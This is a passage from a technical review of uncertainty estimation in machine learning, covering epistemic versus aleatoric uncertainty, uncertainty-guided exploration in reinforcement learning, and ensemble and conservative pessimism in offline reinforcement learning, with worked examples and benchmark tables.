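$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\bigl[(f(x) - \bar{f}(x))^2\bigr]}_{\text{spread of plausible functions}} + \underbrace{(\bar{f}(x) - \hat{y}(x))^2}_{\text{the model's own error}}$$

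Suppose half the plausible functions have the value 8 at $x$ and the other half 12, and the model predicts 13. The variance of these values is 4, the squared distance between their mean of 10 and the prediction is 9, and the epistemic uncertainty is the sum, 13. An ensemble whose members all predict close to 13 would give an estimate of epistemic uncertainty near zero.

The 17 methods in the test had average rank correlations of 0.16 to 0.69 with the true epistemic uncertainty and 0.42 to 0.86 with the true noise. The two methods that came closest on both use Gaussian processes. They were VLGP and a version of SNGP that also predicts noise varying with the input. An evidential network and a network trained to predict its own errors did worst on epistemic uncertainty. Every method tracked the spread of plausible functions more closely than the full epistemic uncertainty, so they mostly missed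 the model's own error.

Entanglement looks milder in this test than Mucsányi and colleagues found. The true noise and the true spread in these tasks had an average correlation of 0.42. The two parts of a deep ensemble's uncertainty estimate had a correlation of 0.36, slightly below the true value, while SWAG's had a correlation of 0.57. One method based on decision trees had a correlation of 1.00, so its two outputs gave the same ranking. Measured against the full epistemic uncertainty, which includes the model's own error, most methods' two parts were clearly too strongly correlated.

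For the four methods that compute epistemic uncertainty from a single network's features, spectral normalization raised the correlation of their estimates with the truth by about 0.10. A stronger penalty on large weights achieved at most half of that gain. Spectral normalization made no difference to ensembles or dropout. These results are better evidence for spectral normalization than the image experiments, although the networks were shallow.

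Wizgall and colleagues also checked whether detecting unfamiliar inputs is a fair stand-in. They trained on the chemistry of white wines and used red wines as the unfamiliar inputs. They made the comparison once with all the wines and once with only red and white wines equally far from the training data.

| Score | AUROC, all wines | AUROC, equal distance |
|---|---|---|
| VLGP | 0.979 | 0.534 |
| SNGP with varying noise | 0.976 | 0.547 |
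| Deep ensemble | 0.968 | 0.666 |
| Evidential network | 0.482 | 0.569 |
| Mahalanobis distance alone | 0.982 | 0.537 |
| Classifier trained to tell red from white | 0.997 | 0.954 |

The ranking of methods by detection performance closely matches the ranking by true uncertainty only when distance is enough to identify unfamiliar inputs. When it isn't, the deep ensemble does best because its members disagree more about unusual combinations of features. A detection benchmark can therefore favour either kind of method, depending on which unfamiliar inputs it contains.

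These results don't settle which method to use on images. The tasks were regression on tables with modest numbers of columns, where distance between inputs is meaningful before any network processes them. For images, a useful distance depends on learned features, which can collapse. SNGP came close to the truth here but fell below an ordinary network on ImageNet in the *probly* benchmark. Nobody has a reference posterior for photographs to compare with. One of the three kinds of function also came from a Gaussian process, which suits the two best methods, although they also did best on the other two kinds.

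### Is the distinction worth keeping?

Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025) argue in *Position* that current estimates of epistemic uncertainty are fundamentally incomplete. One reason they give is systematic error, which they call bias. A regression network learns the size of the noise from how far the training outcomes fall from its own predictions. If the true noise variance is 1 and the network's prediction is off by 3, the average squared deviation is $1 + 3^2 = 10$, which the network learns as the noise variance. Its aleatoric estimate therefore includes the model's own error. If all members of an ensemble make the same error, the epistemic estimate stays low.

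They show this on artificial data in which the outcome oscillates rapidly with almost no noise on the left and changes slowly with a lot of noise on the right. The ensemble smoothed over the oscillations and overestimated the noise there, and its epistemic uncertainty was low even though it had failed to learn that region. Wizgall and colleagues' results support this point across many more tasks.

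Methods for estimating a model's ignorance capture only some of the variation in what training could have produced. A different random initialization or a different training sample would have given a different network. An ordinary deep ensemble varies the initialization but trains every member on the same data, so it misses the variation due to the training sample. Jiménez and colleagues conclude that such estimates should be used in high-stakes decisions only if users fully understand their limitations.

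Other critics object to the definitions. *Reexamining the Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Dichotomy* reviews popular definitions that contradict each other and recommends a wider range of uncertainties matched to practical tasks, particularly for language models. Young's proof relies on a kind of ignorance that more of the same data cannot remove. Suppose every training photograph of a bird species shows a male, and the classifier must decide whether a female has a striped wing. More photographs of males would not help, but one photograph of a female would. This uncertainty isn't noise, but it also doesn't shrink as the training set grows, which is the usual test for ignorance in the model. Whether it can be reduced depends on which data someone can collect.

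Alamri and colleagues trained a classifier limited to straight boundaries on two classes separated by a curve. Even with plentiful data, it remained more uncertain than the true probabilities warranted. The usual definition would count that excess as noise, but it came from the model, and a wider neural network removed it. In another of their experiments, a flexible network trained on few examples was overconfident, and more data made it more uncertain and brought it closer to the truth.

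According to Alamri and colleagues, a 2026 paper by Sale and colleagues defends the distinction while accepting most of these examples. On this view, "reducible" has a meaning only once someone states what may change: the amount of data, the features or the class of models. The same uncertainty can then be aleatoric in one setting and epistemic in another without contradiction, and the failures are due to particular formulas. This preserves the concept but leaves a practical problem, because the number a developer gets from an ensemble comes from one of those formulas.

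One practical reason to keep the distinction is that reducing each kind of uncertainty requires different data. *Reducing Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty through Multi-Modal Data Acquisition* (Hoarau, Destercke and colleagues, 2025) presents a procedure based on this difference. For each new case, it forms a conformal prediction set and accepts the answer if the set contains a single class. Otherwise, it collects labels on similar cases and retrains the model if epistemic uncertainty is larger, or adds another kind of measurement for the case at hand if aleatoric uncertainty is larger. On hospital data, it could start with the patient's record, then add laboratory tests and then microbiological cultures. Enlarging the training set reduced the number of rejections caused by epistemic uncertainty, as the procedure assumes.

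The weak step is comparing the two parts, which assumes they are on the same scale. Hoarau and colleagues call this a reasonable default, and it worked in their experiments. But in the largest EfficientNets, the epistemic part was only about a fifth of the total. With networks like those, the procedure would tend to order another test for the patient even when the real problem was too few training cases.

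## Exploration in reinforcement learning

A reinforcement-learning agent collects its own training data, so an estimate of its uncertainty can guide which actions it tries next. Many agents instead explore at random. The deep Q-network (DQN), which made Atari video games a standard test, uses a rule called $\varepsilon$-greedy. It takes a random action with a small probability $\varepsilon$ and otherwise takes the action with the highest estimated value.

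### Why random trial fails

In a chain where only one sequence of $N$ left-or-right choices earns a reward, a random attempt succeeds with probability $2^{-N}$. An agent that chooses at random therefore needs about $2^N$ attempts on average, or roughly 1,000 for 10 choices and a million for 20. If every wrong choice leads to a recognizable dead end, an agent that remembers what it has tried needs at most $N+1$ attempts, or 21 for 20 choices.

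Learning can make $\varepsilon$-greedy exploration even less effective. DeepSea is a grid with $N$ rows and $N$ columns in which the agent moves down one row per step and chooses left or right. *EUBRL* (Ma and Lee, 2025) uses the basic version, in which the bottom right corner gives a reward of 1 and each move right has a penalty of $0.01/N$. An agent that hasn't yet found the corner learns only that moving right lowers its reward, so it comes to prefer left. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$ it then moves right 5% of the time, and the chance of ten such moves in a row is about one in ten trillion.

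The best-known example is Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the player collects keys and treasure in a series of rooms full of traps. Random actions earn a reward about once in half a million steps, according to *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration* (2018). The method in that paper avoids the problem by starting each attempt from a state in a recorded successful game. Many other Atari games give small rewards along the best route. Osband, Blundell and colleagues suggest in *Deep Exploration via Bootstrapped DQN* (2016) that this may be why random exploration does so well on them.

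### Optimism and Thompson sampling

An optimistic agent ranks actions by their estimated value plus a bonus for uncertainty, and this bonus shrinks as the agent gains experience. If there are few enough states to count visits, the bonus can be $1/\sqrt{n}$ after $n$ visits, which falls from 1 after the first visit to 0.1 after the hundredth.

Thompson sampling, which dates from 1933, draws one hypothesis from the agent's beliefs and acts as if it were true. In the earlier example, a robot has a familiar corridor worth $8 \pm 0.5$ and an unfamiliar one worth $7 \pm 3$. The optimistic robot always starts with the unfamiliar corridor. Thompson sampling draws one value for each corridor and picks the higher, so it chooses the unfamiliar corridor about 37% of the time if these figures are the means and standard deviations of normal distributions. *Deep Exploration via Randomized Value Functions*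 (2017) explains that this encourages experimentation because uncertainty about an action's value becomes variance in the sampled estimate.

In a long task, the agent also has to stick with its hypothesis. Suppose half of its hypotheses put a treasure at the left end of a long corridor and half at the right end. If the agent draws a new hypothesis at every step, it wanders back and forth around the middle. If it keeps one for the whole attempt, it walks straight to one end and finds out whether the treasure is there. Researchers use the term "deep exploration" for exploration that follows a plan over many steps.

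### Passing uncertainty back through time

Deep exploration requires the agent to be uncertain about the value of actions whose immediate results it knows. Suppose the agent knows that state $s_1$ always leads to state $s_2$ without a reward, but doesn't know the value of $s_2$. The value of $s_1$ is then as uncertain as that of $s_2$, apart from the discount.

Ordinary training can lose this uncertainty, as Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018), in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, show. Let the network predict a mean $\mu$ and a variance $\sigma^2$ for $s_1$, and let the training target from $s_2$ have mean $\mu_Y$ and variance $\sigma_Y^2$. If the two are drawn independently, their expected squared difference is

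$$(\mu - \mu_Y)^2 + \sigma^2 + \sigma_Y^2$$

This is smallest when $\mu = \mu_Y$ and $\sigma = 0$. The network therefore becomes certain about $s_1$, however uncertain $s_2$ is.

O'Donoghue, Osband and colleagues (2017), in *The Uncertainty Bellman Equation and Exploration*, pass the variance back explicitly, in the same way that the Bellman equation passes back value. With a discount factor $\gamma$, their equation is

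$$u(s,a) = \nu(s,a) + \gamma^2\, \mathbb{E}\bigl[u(s',a')\bigr]$$

Here $\nu$ is the local uncertainty, which comes from not knowing the reward and the next state for this action, and $u$ is the uncertainty about the action's long-term value. The discount is squared because multiplying a random quantity by $\gamma$ multiplies its variance by $\gamma^2$. With a discount of 0.9, variance five steps ahead is multiplied by $0.81^5$, or about 0.35. If a room five steps away has a variance of 9 and everything on the way is known, the first step towards it has a variance of 3.1, or a standard deviation of 1.8.

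O'Donoghue and colleagues proved that $u$ is at least the true posterior variance of the value if the policy is fixed, rewards are bounded and the agent cannot revisit a state within an episode. When visits are counted, the local uncertainty is at most a constant divided by the number of visits.

The equation also shows that adding up ordinary bonuses along a path can overstate the path's uncertainty. Compare one uncertain reward of variance 1 with ten rewards in a row, each of variance 0.1. If the errors are independent, both options have a total variance of 1, but a bonus equal to the standard deviation is 1 for the single reward and adds up to $10 \times \sqrt{0.1} = 3.16$ for the path. In a simulation with ten-step paths, an agent with such a bonus took significantly longer to discover that the single reward was better.

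For Atari games, O'Donoghue and colleagues gave DQN a second output that estimates $u$. They computed the local uncertainty from the features in the network's last layer, so it is low when the agent has often seen similar features. The agent uses Thompson sampling instead of $\varepsilon$-greedy, drawing each action's value from a normal distribution with variance proportional to $u$. These changes slowed DQN by only about 10%. The table gives results on 57 games after 200 million frames, averaged over three runs and scaled so that human performance is 100.

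| Exploration method | Median score | Games above human level |
|---|---|---|
| $\varepsilon$-greedy | 79 | 21 |
| $\varepsilon$-greedy plus an uncertainty bonus | 77 | 24 |
| Uncertainty Bellman equation, one-step updates | 95 | 26 |
| Uncertainty Bellman equation, 150-step updates | 126 | 35 |

The bonus agent used the same local uncertainty and one-step updates as the agent in the third row, so those two are the fair comparison. The bonus agent's lower score suggests that passing back variance matters, but it also kept $\varepsilon$-greedy, which may explain some of the gap. These networks break the proof's assumptions, and O'Donoghue and colleagues call the method a heuristic. On Montezuma's Revenge, the 150-step version reached about 3,000 points after 500 million frames, which takes the player through several rooms.

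### Acting on one member of an ensemble

Bootstrapped DQN approximates Thompson sampling with an ensemble. Its network has one shared trunk and ten output heads, each of which estimates the value of every action. The agent picks one head at random at the start of each episode and follows it until the episode ends. When the heads disagree about which action is best, the agent's choice varies from one episode to the next, so it explores without computing an uncertainty score.

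Each head trains toward its own estimate of the next state's value. If one head overestimates the value of an untried action at the far end of a chain of states, training spreads that overestimate back through the chain to the start. The method is named after the bootstrap, a statistical technique that would train each head on a different random sample of the data. On Atari the sampling made little difference, so Osband and colleagues trained every head on all the data and relied on different random starting weights to make the heads differ.

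"Deep Exploration via Bootstrapped DQN" tested agents on chains of increasing length, counting a chain as learned after 100 optimal episodes. For a chain of $N$ states, any method without deep exploration needs at least $99 + 2^{N-11}$ episodes on average, which exceeds the paper's limit of 2,000 at 22 states. Only bootstrapped DQN did well on long chains. The same ten heads failed when the agent took a majority vote or picked a new head at every step, so the agent needed to follow one head for a whole episode as well as have an uncertainty estimate.

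The gains on 49 Atari games were smaller. Bootstrapped DQN reached human performance about 30% faster than DQN on average, but their peak scores were roughly similar. On Montezuma's Revenge, Bootstrapped DQN reached the first key after 20 million frames, whereas DQN received no reward in 200 million. However, Bootstrapped DQN failed to learn properly from reaching the key.

Random starting weights are a fragile source of disagreement. In a game that has given no reward so far, every head can fit the data by predicting zero everywhere, and then no head has a reason to go anywhere new. Randomized prior functions, which Osband and colleagues introduced in 2018, prevent this by adding a fixed random network $p_k$ to each head's trainable network $f_k$:

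$$Q_k(s,a) = f_k(s,a) + p_k(s,a)$$

Training adjusts $f_k$ so that the sum $f_k + p_k$ fits the data. If $p_k$ is 0.7 at a visited state that gave no reward, training brings $f_k$ to about $-0.7$ there, and the sum to about zero. At an unvisited state, $p_k$ might be 1.2 and $f_k$ only $-0.5$. Head $k$ then predicts 0.7, so an agent following that head tries to reach the state. For linear models with Gaussian noise, the procedure gives exact samples from the posterior if the training data are also perturbed with noise. The 2018 paper reports that ensembles with these priors significantly outperformed ensembles without them.

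Osband and colleagues proved that copying every training example a thousand times does not change Monte Carlo dropout's distribution of predictions. An agent that relies on this distribution therefore cannot distinguish an action it has tried once from one it has tried a thousand times with the same result.

A network with ten heads provides only ten hypotheses. Epistemic neural networks (2023) generalize this by taking a random index $z$ as an extra input, and each value of $z$ selects one hypothesis. An epinet is a small network of this kind attached to a large ordinary one. It receives the large network's features and $z$, and outputs a correction to the prediction. The spread of the corrected predictions over values of $z$ measures epistemic uncertainty without many copies of the large network. Like a head with a randomized prior, an epinet combines a trainable part with a fixed random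 part.

### Novelty from a random network

Random network distillation (RND) needs no ensemble. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, start with a network $f$ whose random weights never change. A second network $\hat{f}$ learns to copy its output on the screens the agent has visited. The bonus for a screen $x$ is the copying error:

$$i(x) = \lVert \hat{f}(x) - f(x) \rVert^2$$

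The copying network's error is small for familiar screens and usually larger for new ones. In a test on handwritten digits, the network trained on zeros mixed with a varying number of examples of another digit. Its error on new images of that digit fell steadily as the number of examples grew, much as a count-based bonus would.

Random network distillation (RND) is closely related to randomized priors. If every member of an ensemble with random priors is trained to predict zero, each member's trainable part has to learn the negative of its random prior. The remaining error is an estimate of how much the members still disagree.

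The agent learns separate value estimates for the game's rewards and for the bonuses, and adds them. The estimate for bonuses includes those from later games, because a player who dies trying a risky jump can still explore in the next attempt. With no game rewards, one run found 21 rooms of Montezuma's Revenge. With both kinds of reward, the best agent often found 22 of the first level's 24 rooms and occasionally finished the level. Earlier methods without demonstrations or access to the game's internal state had found about half the rooms.

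Most of these runs used 1.97 billion frames, about ten times as many as the 57-game comparison above, so the scores do not show that RND's bonus is better than the uncertainty Bellman equation. RND also measures only how new a screen is, so a new pattern on a wall can earn the same bonus as a new door, even though only the door could change what the agent should do.

### The noisy television

Suppose an agent earns a bonus equal to its error in predicting the next frame, and one room contains a television showing static. The static never becomes predictable, so the agent can collect the largest bonus by staying in front of the television. This is called the noisy-television problem, and it is the same problem as an agent that keeps pulling a slot machine because the payouts are random.

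Burda and colleagues trace prediction error to four causes: too little data, randomness in what the network must predict, a network that lacks the necessary information or flexibility, and training that fails to find the best fit. An exploring agent should seek out only errors from the first cause. RND avoids the second and third because its target is a fixed function of the current screen, and the copying network can represent that function. The error on static may still stay high until the copying network has learned to handle static in general, because each burst is a new image.

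Distributional reinforcement learning predicts the whole distribution of possible returns, but the spread of that distribution should not guide exploration, because it includes randomness that remains however much the agent learns. For example, if a fair coin gives a return of 0 or 1, the prediction after many tosses still puts half the weight on each value, while the agent's belief about the average return narrows around 0.5. Only the uncertainty in that belief should guide exploration. An ensemble of distributional networks can estimate it with the usual decomposition, by subtracting the estimated noise from the total uncertainty. The result measures disagreement between the members, so it misses any error they all share.

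### Choosing which experience to replay

The same problem occurs during training. DQN stores its experience in a replay memory and trains on random samples from it. Prioritized experience replay, a common improvement from 2016, samples a transition more often when the gap between the critic's estimate and its training target is large. If a transition's reward is random, the gap stays large forever, so training keeps returning to that transition.

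Carrasco-Davis, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Prioritized Experience Replay*, order the memory by how much the agent could learn from each transition. They estimate the total squared error of an ensemble of ten distributional heads, subtract the aleatoric part $A$, and treat the rest as epistemic uncertainty $E$. This $E$ includes the distance between the ensemble's average and the training target as well as the disagreement between heads, so a shared error still counts. The priority is

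$$p = \tfrac{1}{2}\log\left(1 + \frac{E}{A}\right)$$

which is the reduction in entropy when someone with a Gaussian belief of variance $E$ makes one observation with noise variance $A$. If $E = 1$, the priority is 0.35 when the noise variance is 1 but only 0.005 when it is 100.

The division is needed because $E$ alone did not work well. One likely reason is that each training target is a noisy sample, so its distance from the average still contains noise after the subtraction. Dividing by $A$ cancels the scale of that noise.

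In a test with five slot machines that had the same average payout but different amounts of noise, the agent learned the averages more accurately with the new priority than with the usual one. It did nearly as well as with a priority computed from the true errors, which no real agent could know. On 57 Atari games with three runs each, the new priority also led to a higher median score. One comparison agent had the same ensemble of ten heads and differed only in its use of the usual priority, so the ensemble alone cannot explain the gain. The ensemble increased training time by 12% on a GPU and by 60% on a CPU.

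Rajakrishnan, Desell and colleagues (2026) tried a simpler rule in *Uncertainty-Driven Replay Memory for Reinforcement Learning*. Their agent, which builds on CEQR-DQN, stores a transition twice if it earned a reward and its epistemic uncertainty, estimated by an evidential network, exceeds a threshold that falls during training. They compared two versions of the rule with CEQR-DQN itself and UADQN, another uncertainty-aware agent. The table gives average reward over ten trials, with the better of the two versions in the last column. The first five games are simplified Atari games.

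| Game | UADQN | CEQR-DQN | Uncertain transitions stored twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 15.1 | 34.2 | 35.2 |
| Breakout | 15.2 | 13.4 | 22.6 |
| Freeway | 56.7 | 51.3 | 51.1 |
| Seaquest | 8.0 | 19.9 | 28.3 |
| Space Invaders | 78 | 222 | 258 |
| CartPole | 240 | 261 | 294 |
| FrozenLake | 0.41 | 0.36 | 0.41 |
| Acrobot | −94 | −111 | −131 |
| MountainCar | −143 | −172 | −188 |

The gains on Seaquest and Space Invaders are clear, but those on Asterix and CartPole are small compared with the variation between trials, and the method performed worse on Freeway, Acrobot and MountainCar. Because the rule duplicates only rewarded transitions, some of the benefit may come from repeating successes, regardless of their uncertainty.

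### New methods against simple baselines

EUBRL, from Ma and Lee, changes how an agent combines uncertainty with reward. An optimistic agent adds a bonus to an estimated reward that may itself be unreliable. EUBRL instead takes a weighted average of the estimated reward $\hat{r}$ and the epistemic uncertainty $E$:

$$r_{\text{EUBRL}} = (1 - P)\,\hat{r} + P E, \qquad P = \frac{E}{E_{\max}}$$

If the maximum uncertainty is 1, the method changes an estimated reward of 0.8 with uncertainty 0.5 to 0.65, while simply adding the uncertainty as a bonus would give 1.3. As the uncertainty approaches its maximum, the influence of the estimated reward shrinks to zero. For problems with a finite number of states, Ma and Lee proved that the method's losses while learning are close to the theoretical minimum for a broad class of priors.

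They compared it with older methods on two small standard problems, Chain and Loop, averaging the total reward over 500 runs of 1,000 steps.

| Method | How it explores | Chain | Loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean-MDP | no bonus | 3,078 | 233 |
| PSRL | Thompson sampling | 3,158 | 377 |
| RMAX | assumes the maximum reward for unknown actions | 3,090 | 394 |
| BEB | bonus that falls with $n$ | 3,430 | 386 |
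| MBIE-EB | bonus of $1/\sqrt{n}$ | 3,462 | not given |
| EUBRL | weighted average | 3,473 | 395 |

On Chain, EUBRL beats the plain count bonus from 2008 by 11 points, less than EUBRL's standard error of 16. On Loop, it beats RMAX by one point. Its advantage is larger on harder problems. In a version of DeepSea with random rewards and movements, EUBRL with a more exploratory prior solved the task in every run, and its lead over other methods grew with the size of the grid. All these problems are small enough for the program to list every state. Ma and Lee also constructed a case with two slot machines in which the agent starts out confident in a wrong belief and, with high probability, keeps choosing the worse machine.

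Diaz-Bone, Bagatella and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Epistemic Value Functions for Optimistic Exploration*, brought the idea of an uncertain value function to simulated robots. Their method, DEVOTE, starts from a fixed random function $g$ and trains a network $c$ to cancel it on visited states, so that $|g + c|$ is large only where the agent has little experience. Another network, $m$, learns how much of this novelty the agent can reach later. The agent explores by maximizing

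$$b(s,a) + \mathbb{E}_z\bigl[\,|g + c|(s,a,z) + m(s,a,z)\,\bigr]$$

where $b$ is the ordinary value estimate and $z$ the index of an epistemic neural network. Earlier methods trained one network on reward and random priors together, which let the random function leak into the value estimate as noise. DEVOTE trains $b$, $c$ and $m$ separately. Every 250,000 steps it also moves the weights of $m$ and of the exploring policy halfway toward new random values, because networks that chase a constantly changing target can lose the ability to learn.

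Diaz-Bone and colleagues tested DEVOTE on five tasks with five runs each. Three had no reward and measured how much of the environment the agent visited:

| Task | Steps | Result |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSea, 50 by 50 | 500,000 | tied with the best baseline |
| Spiral maze | 5 million | most states visited |
| Running robot (Cheetah) | 5 million | most states visited |
| Four-legged robot in a maze | 40 million | highest reward |
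| Robot arm moving a cube | 40 million | highest reward |

An agent that used the uncertainty of a learned simulator to explore improved on random exploration in all three reward-free tasks: DeepSea, Cheetah and the spiral maze. The baselines were inconsistent. RND beat random exploration on DeepSea and Cheetah but failed in the maze, while Thompson sampling with randomized priors did well in the maze and helped little on the other two tasks.

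DEVOTE's lead comes only partly from better uncertainty estimates. Diaz-Bone and colleagues point out that RND uses the same basic signal, the error left after training a network to cancel or copy a random function. In the spiral maze, resetting the weights mattered more than any other component. Diaz-Bone and colleagues also set how quickly $g$ varies for each task separately, after a preliminary comparison of exploration performance, and this setting can affect the results substantially.

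DEVOTE also sums the magnitude of novelty along a path, which O'Donoghue and colleagues criticized in ordinary bonuses, but it explored better than a version that kept the signs. In tasks without rewards, an exaggerated bonus cannot draw the agent away from an action with a higher reward, so the exaggeration may do little harm.

Directed exploration holds up against simpler baselines when rewards are rare, and its advantage over random action can be exponential in the length of the task. Committing to one hypothesis and prioritizing replay also helped in tests that changed nothing else. The evidence that a more refined uncertainty estimate beats a count or RND is weaker. In small problems a count bonus is nearly as good, and in larger ones the refined methods often change the training procedure as well as the estimate, which makes it hard to tell which change produced the gain.

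## Caution in reinforcement learning: fixed datasets, learned simulators and risk

An agent that explores can overestimate the value of an unfamiliar action without lasting harm, because trying the action corrects the estimate. An offline agent learns only from a fixed dataset, such as hospital records or a factory robot's logs, so it cannot try the action and keeps the overestimate until deployment.

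### How maximizing selects errors

In the earlier example of five actions all worth 8, random errors with a standard deviation of 1 raise the highest estimate to 9.16 on average. If every state has five such actions with independent errors and the discount factor is 0.9, the bias builds up from state to state until the estimates are about 10.5 too high.

A fixed dataset makes this worse. Training fits the critic to the recorded actions, but the targets use the current policy's actions. Because the policy is trained to choose actions with high estimated values, it drifts towards unrecorded actions whose values the data never constrained. *Uncertainty-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Diversified Q-Ensemble* (An, Moon and colleagues, 2021) shows the effect on 18 datasets of simulated robots from D4RL, the standard offline benchmark. A score of 0 matches random actions and 100 matches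 an expert trained with live trials. Soft actor-critic (SAC), a common method with two critics, averaged 16, while copying the recorded actions averaged 50.

### Subtracting the disagreement

An ensemble of critics can reveal which values the data leave open. Suppose four critics rate two actions:

| Action | Critics' values | Mean | Standard deviation | Mean minus one | Mean plus one | Minimum |
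|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10, 10.5, 9.5, 10 | 10 | 0.35 | 9.6 | 10.4 | 9.5 |
| B | 18, 6, 14, 10 | 12 | 4.47 | 7.5 | 16.5 | 6 |

An agent that chooses by the mean picks B, as does one that adds an exploration bonus for uncertainty. An agent that subtracts one standard deviation from the mean, or uses the minimum instead, picks A.

*Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) explains the benefit for choices with only an immediate reward $R$. Let $R^-$ be a lower bound that holds for every action, $a^*$ the best action, and $\hat{a}$ the action with the highest lower bound. Then

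$$R(a^*) - R(\hat{a}) \le R(a^*) - R^-(\hat{a}) \le R(a^*) - R^-(a^*)$$

A pessimistic agent picks the action with the highest lower bound on its value. If the lower bounds are valid, it loses at most the gap between the best action's true value and its lower bound. For example, if the best action is worth 10 and its lower bound is 9.6, the agent loses at most 0.4, however inaccurate the estimates for other actions are. An agent that picks the action with the highest mean estimate can lose an amount that depends on the largest error across all actions. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that a pessimistic agent also avoids actions that the dataset covers poorly, even if their true value is high.

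An and colleagues found that a very simple form of pessimism works well. Their SAC-N is SAC with $N$ critics instead of two, and it uses the lowest of the $N$ values both to train the critics and to choose actions. If the critics' values follow a normal distribution with mean $m$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the expected minimum is about

$$m - \Phi^{-1}\left(\frac{N - \pi/8}{N - \pi/4 + 1}\right)\sigma$$

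where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. Two critics subtract about 0.6 standard deviations, 50 subtract 2.25 and 500 subtract 3.03. The number of critics therefore sets the degree of caution, but each further step requires many more of them.

The table gives some of their D4RL scores. "Medium" data come from a policy about a third as good as the expert. Conservative Q-learning (CQL) lowers the values of unrecorded actions without measuring uncertainty. EDAC refines SAC-N.

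| Dataset | Copying | CQL | SAC-N | EDAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, medium | 43.2 | 46.9 | 67.5 | 65.9 |
| Hopper, medium | 54.1 | 61.9 | 100.3 | 101.6 |
| Walker2d, medium | 70.9 | 79.5 | 87.9 | 92.5 |
| Walker2d, expert | 108.7 | 109.3 | 107.4 | 115.1 |
| Average of all 18 | 49.9 | 73.7 | 84.5 | 85.2 |

From records of a mediocre one-legged hopper, SAC-N learned to hop as well as the expert. But it needed 200 to 500 critics on the hopper tasks. An and colleagues traced this to critics that respond alike to small changes in an action. Suppose two critics both give a recorded action a value of 10, and their values rise by 2.0 and 2.1 per unit of extra force. One unit away they predict 12.0 and 12.1, so they barely disagree about an action nobody tried. If the slopes were 2 and −1, the critics would predict 12 and 9, and the minimum would hold the policy back. In general, for a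 step of length $k$ in direction $w$,

$$\operatorname{Var}\bigl(Q_j(s, a + kw)\bigr) \approx k^2\, \operatorname{Var}\bigl(\langle w, \nabla_a Q_j(s,a)\rangle\bigr)$$

EDAC adds a training term that makes the critics' slopes differ more from one another. It needed fewer than 50 critics on the hopper tasks and took 30.8 seconds per 1,000 training steps, compared with 44.1 for SAC with 500 critics and 38.2 for CQL. The extra diversity also helped when data was scarce. On 5,000 recorded steps of people using a robotic hand to turn a pen, SAC-N scored 9.5, copying the recorded actions scored 25.8, and EDAC scored 52.1.

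However, EDAC's disagreement comes partly from its training term, which spreads the critics' slopes around every recorded action, even where the data already determine the values nearby. The disagreement is therefore useful for restraining the policy, but it is a doubtful estimate of the critics' uncertainty.

### Keeping the critics independent

In SAC-N and EDAC, every critic trains toward the same pessimistic target. In *Why So Pessimistic?*, Ghasemipour, Gu and Nachum (2022) prove that shared targets can produce optimism, because a network's generalization can link two values negatively, so that lowering the target at one state raises the estimate at another. Suppose state $s_1$ has its own penalty of 1, and half of any penalty at $s_2$ is subtracted from the penalty at $s_1$. If the penalty at $s_2$ is 3, the net penalty at $s_1$ is $1 - 1.5 = -0.5$, which is a bonus. In 221 of 1,000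 random toy problems with linear critics, at least one state got such a bonus.

MSG trains each critic toward its own estimate of the next state's value and subtracts the critics' disagreement, measured as a standard deviation, only when it updates the policy. The linked errors therefore act on each critic separately before MSG computes the standard deviation, which can't be negative.

Tests of MSG used D4RL's ant mazes, where the data show a four-legged robot wandering along arbitrary paths and the agent must combine pieces of these paths into a route to the goal. During training, the IQL method avoids evaluating actions that are not in the dataset.

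| Maze data | CQL | IQL | MSG, 4 critics | MSG, 64 critics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium, "play" | 61.2 | 71.2 | 83.0 | 89.6 |
| Medium, "diverse" | 53.7 | 70.0 | 83.0 | 88.6 |
| Large, "play" | 15.8 | 39.6 | 46.8 | 72.6 |
| Large, "diverse" | 14.9 | 47.5 | 58.2 | 71.4 |

Versions with shared targets failed completely on these mazes with both 4 and 64 critics. Their code differed from MSG's in only two lines, so this is strong evidence that independent targets matter.

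The evidence on easier tasks conflicts. Ghasemipour and colleagues found that using a shared minimum performed much worse on 7 of 12 robot datasets when they raised the number of critics from 4 to 64, while An and colleagues got excellent results with a shared minimum over hundreds of critics. An and colleagues varied the number of critics by dataset, which may explain part of the conflict.

MSG's published scores also benefit from tuning, because they are for the best setting in each maze. Finding that setting requires running the trained agents in the maze, and a hospital or factory with only recorded data can't do the equivalent. The MSG scores in the table come from agents that subtracted four or eight standard deviations, far more than the textbook one.

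Ghasemipour and colleagues tried three ways to reduce the computation an ensemble needs: a shared trunk with several output heads, BatchEnsemble, and a method that trains several predictors inside one network. All three were competitive on the easier robot tasks but failed for most settings in the ant mazes. Sixty-four separate critics trained at about a ninth of the speed of one critic, while 64 heads on a shared trunk trained at 88% of the single-critic speed. The same trade-off appeared in the image experiments, where ensemble members that shared most of their weights saved computation but disagreed too little.

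### Pessimism without an uncertainty estimate

CQL, from Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, needs no ensemble disagreement. To the critic's usual loss it adds

$$\alpha\Bigl(\log \sum_a e^{Q(s,a)} - Q(s, a_{\text{data}})\Bigr)$$

where $a_{\text{data}}$ is the recorded action and $\alpha$ the strength of the penalty. This is the loss of a softmax classifier that uses the values as logits to predict which action the record contains. If the recorded action has a value of 10 and the only alternative has 12, the term in brackets is 2.13. Training can reduce it by lowering the alternative's value or raising the recorded one's. With an alternative at 7, the term is only 0.05, so the penalty falls mostly on unrecorded actions that look better than the recorded one.

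Kumar and colleagues proved that a large enough $\alpha$ keeps the policy's average estimated value below its true value in simplified settings, though individual recorded actions may still be overrated. They then measured the difference between predicted and true value on three hopper datasets:

| Data | Lower of 2 critics | Lowest of 20 critics | CQL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | +26 trillion | +885,000 | −7.5 |
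| Mixed | +15 million | +2,470 | −10.9 |
| Medium and expert | +3.7 million | +24,050 | −43.2 |

Twenty critics were far too few, which fits An and colleagues' later finding that the hopper needs hundreds.

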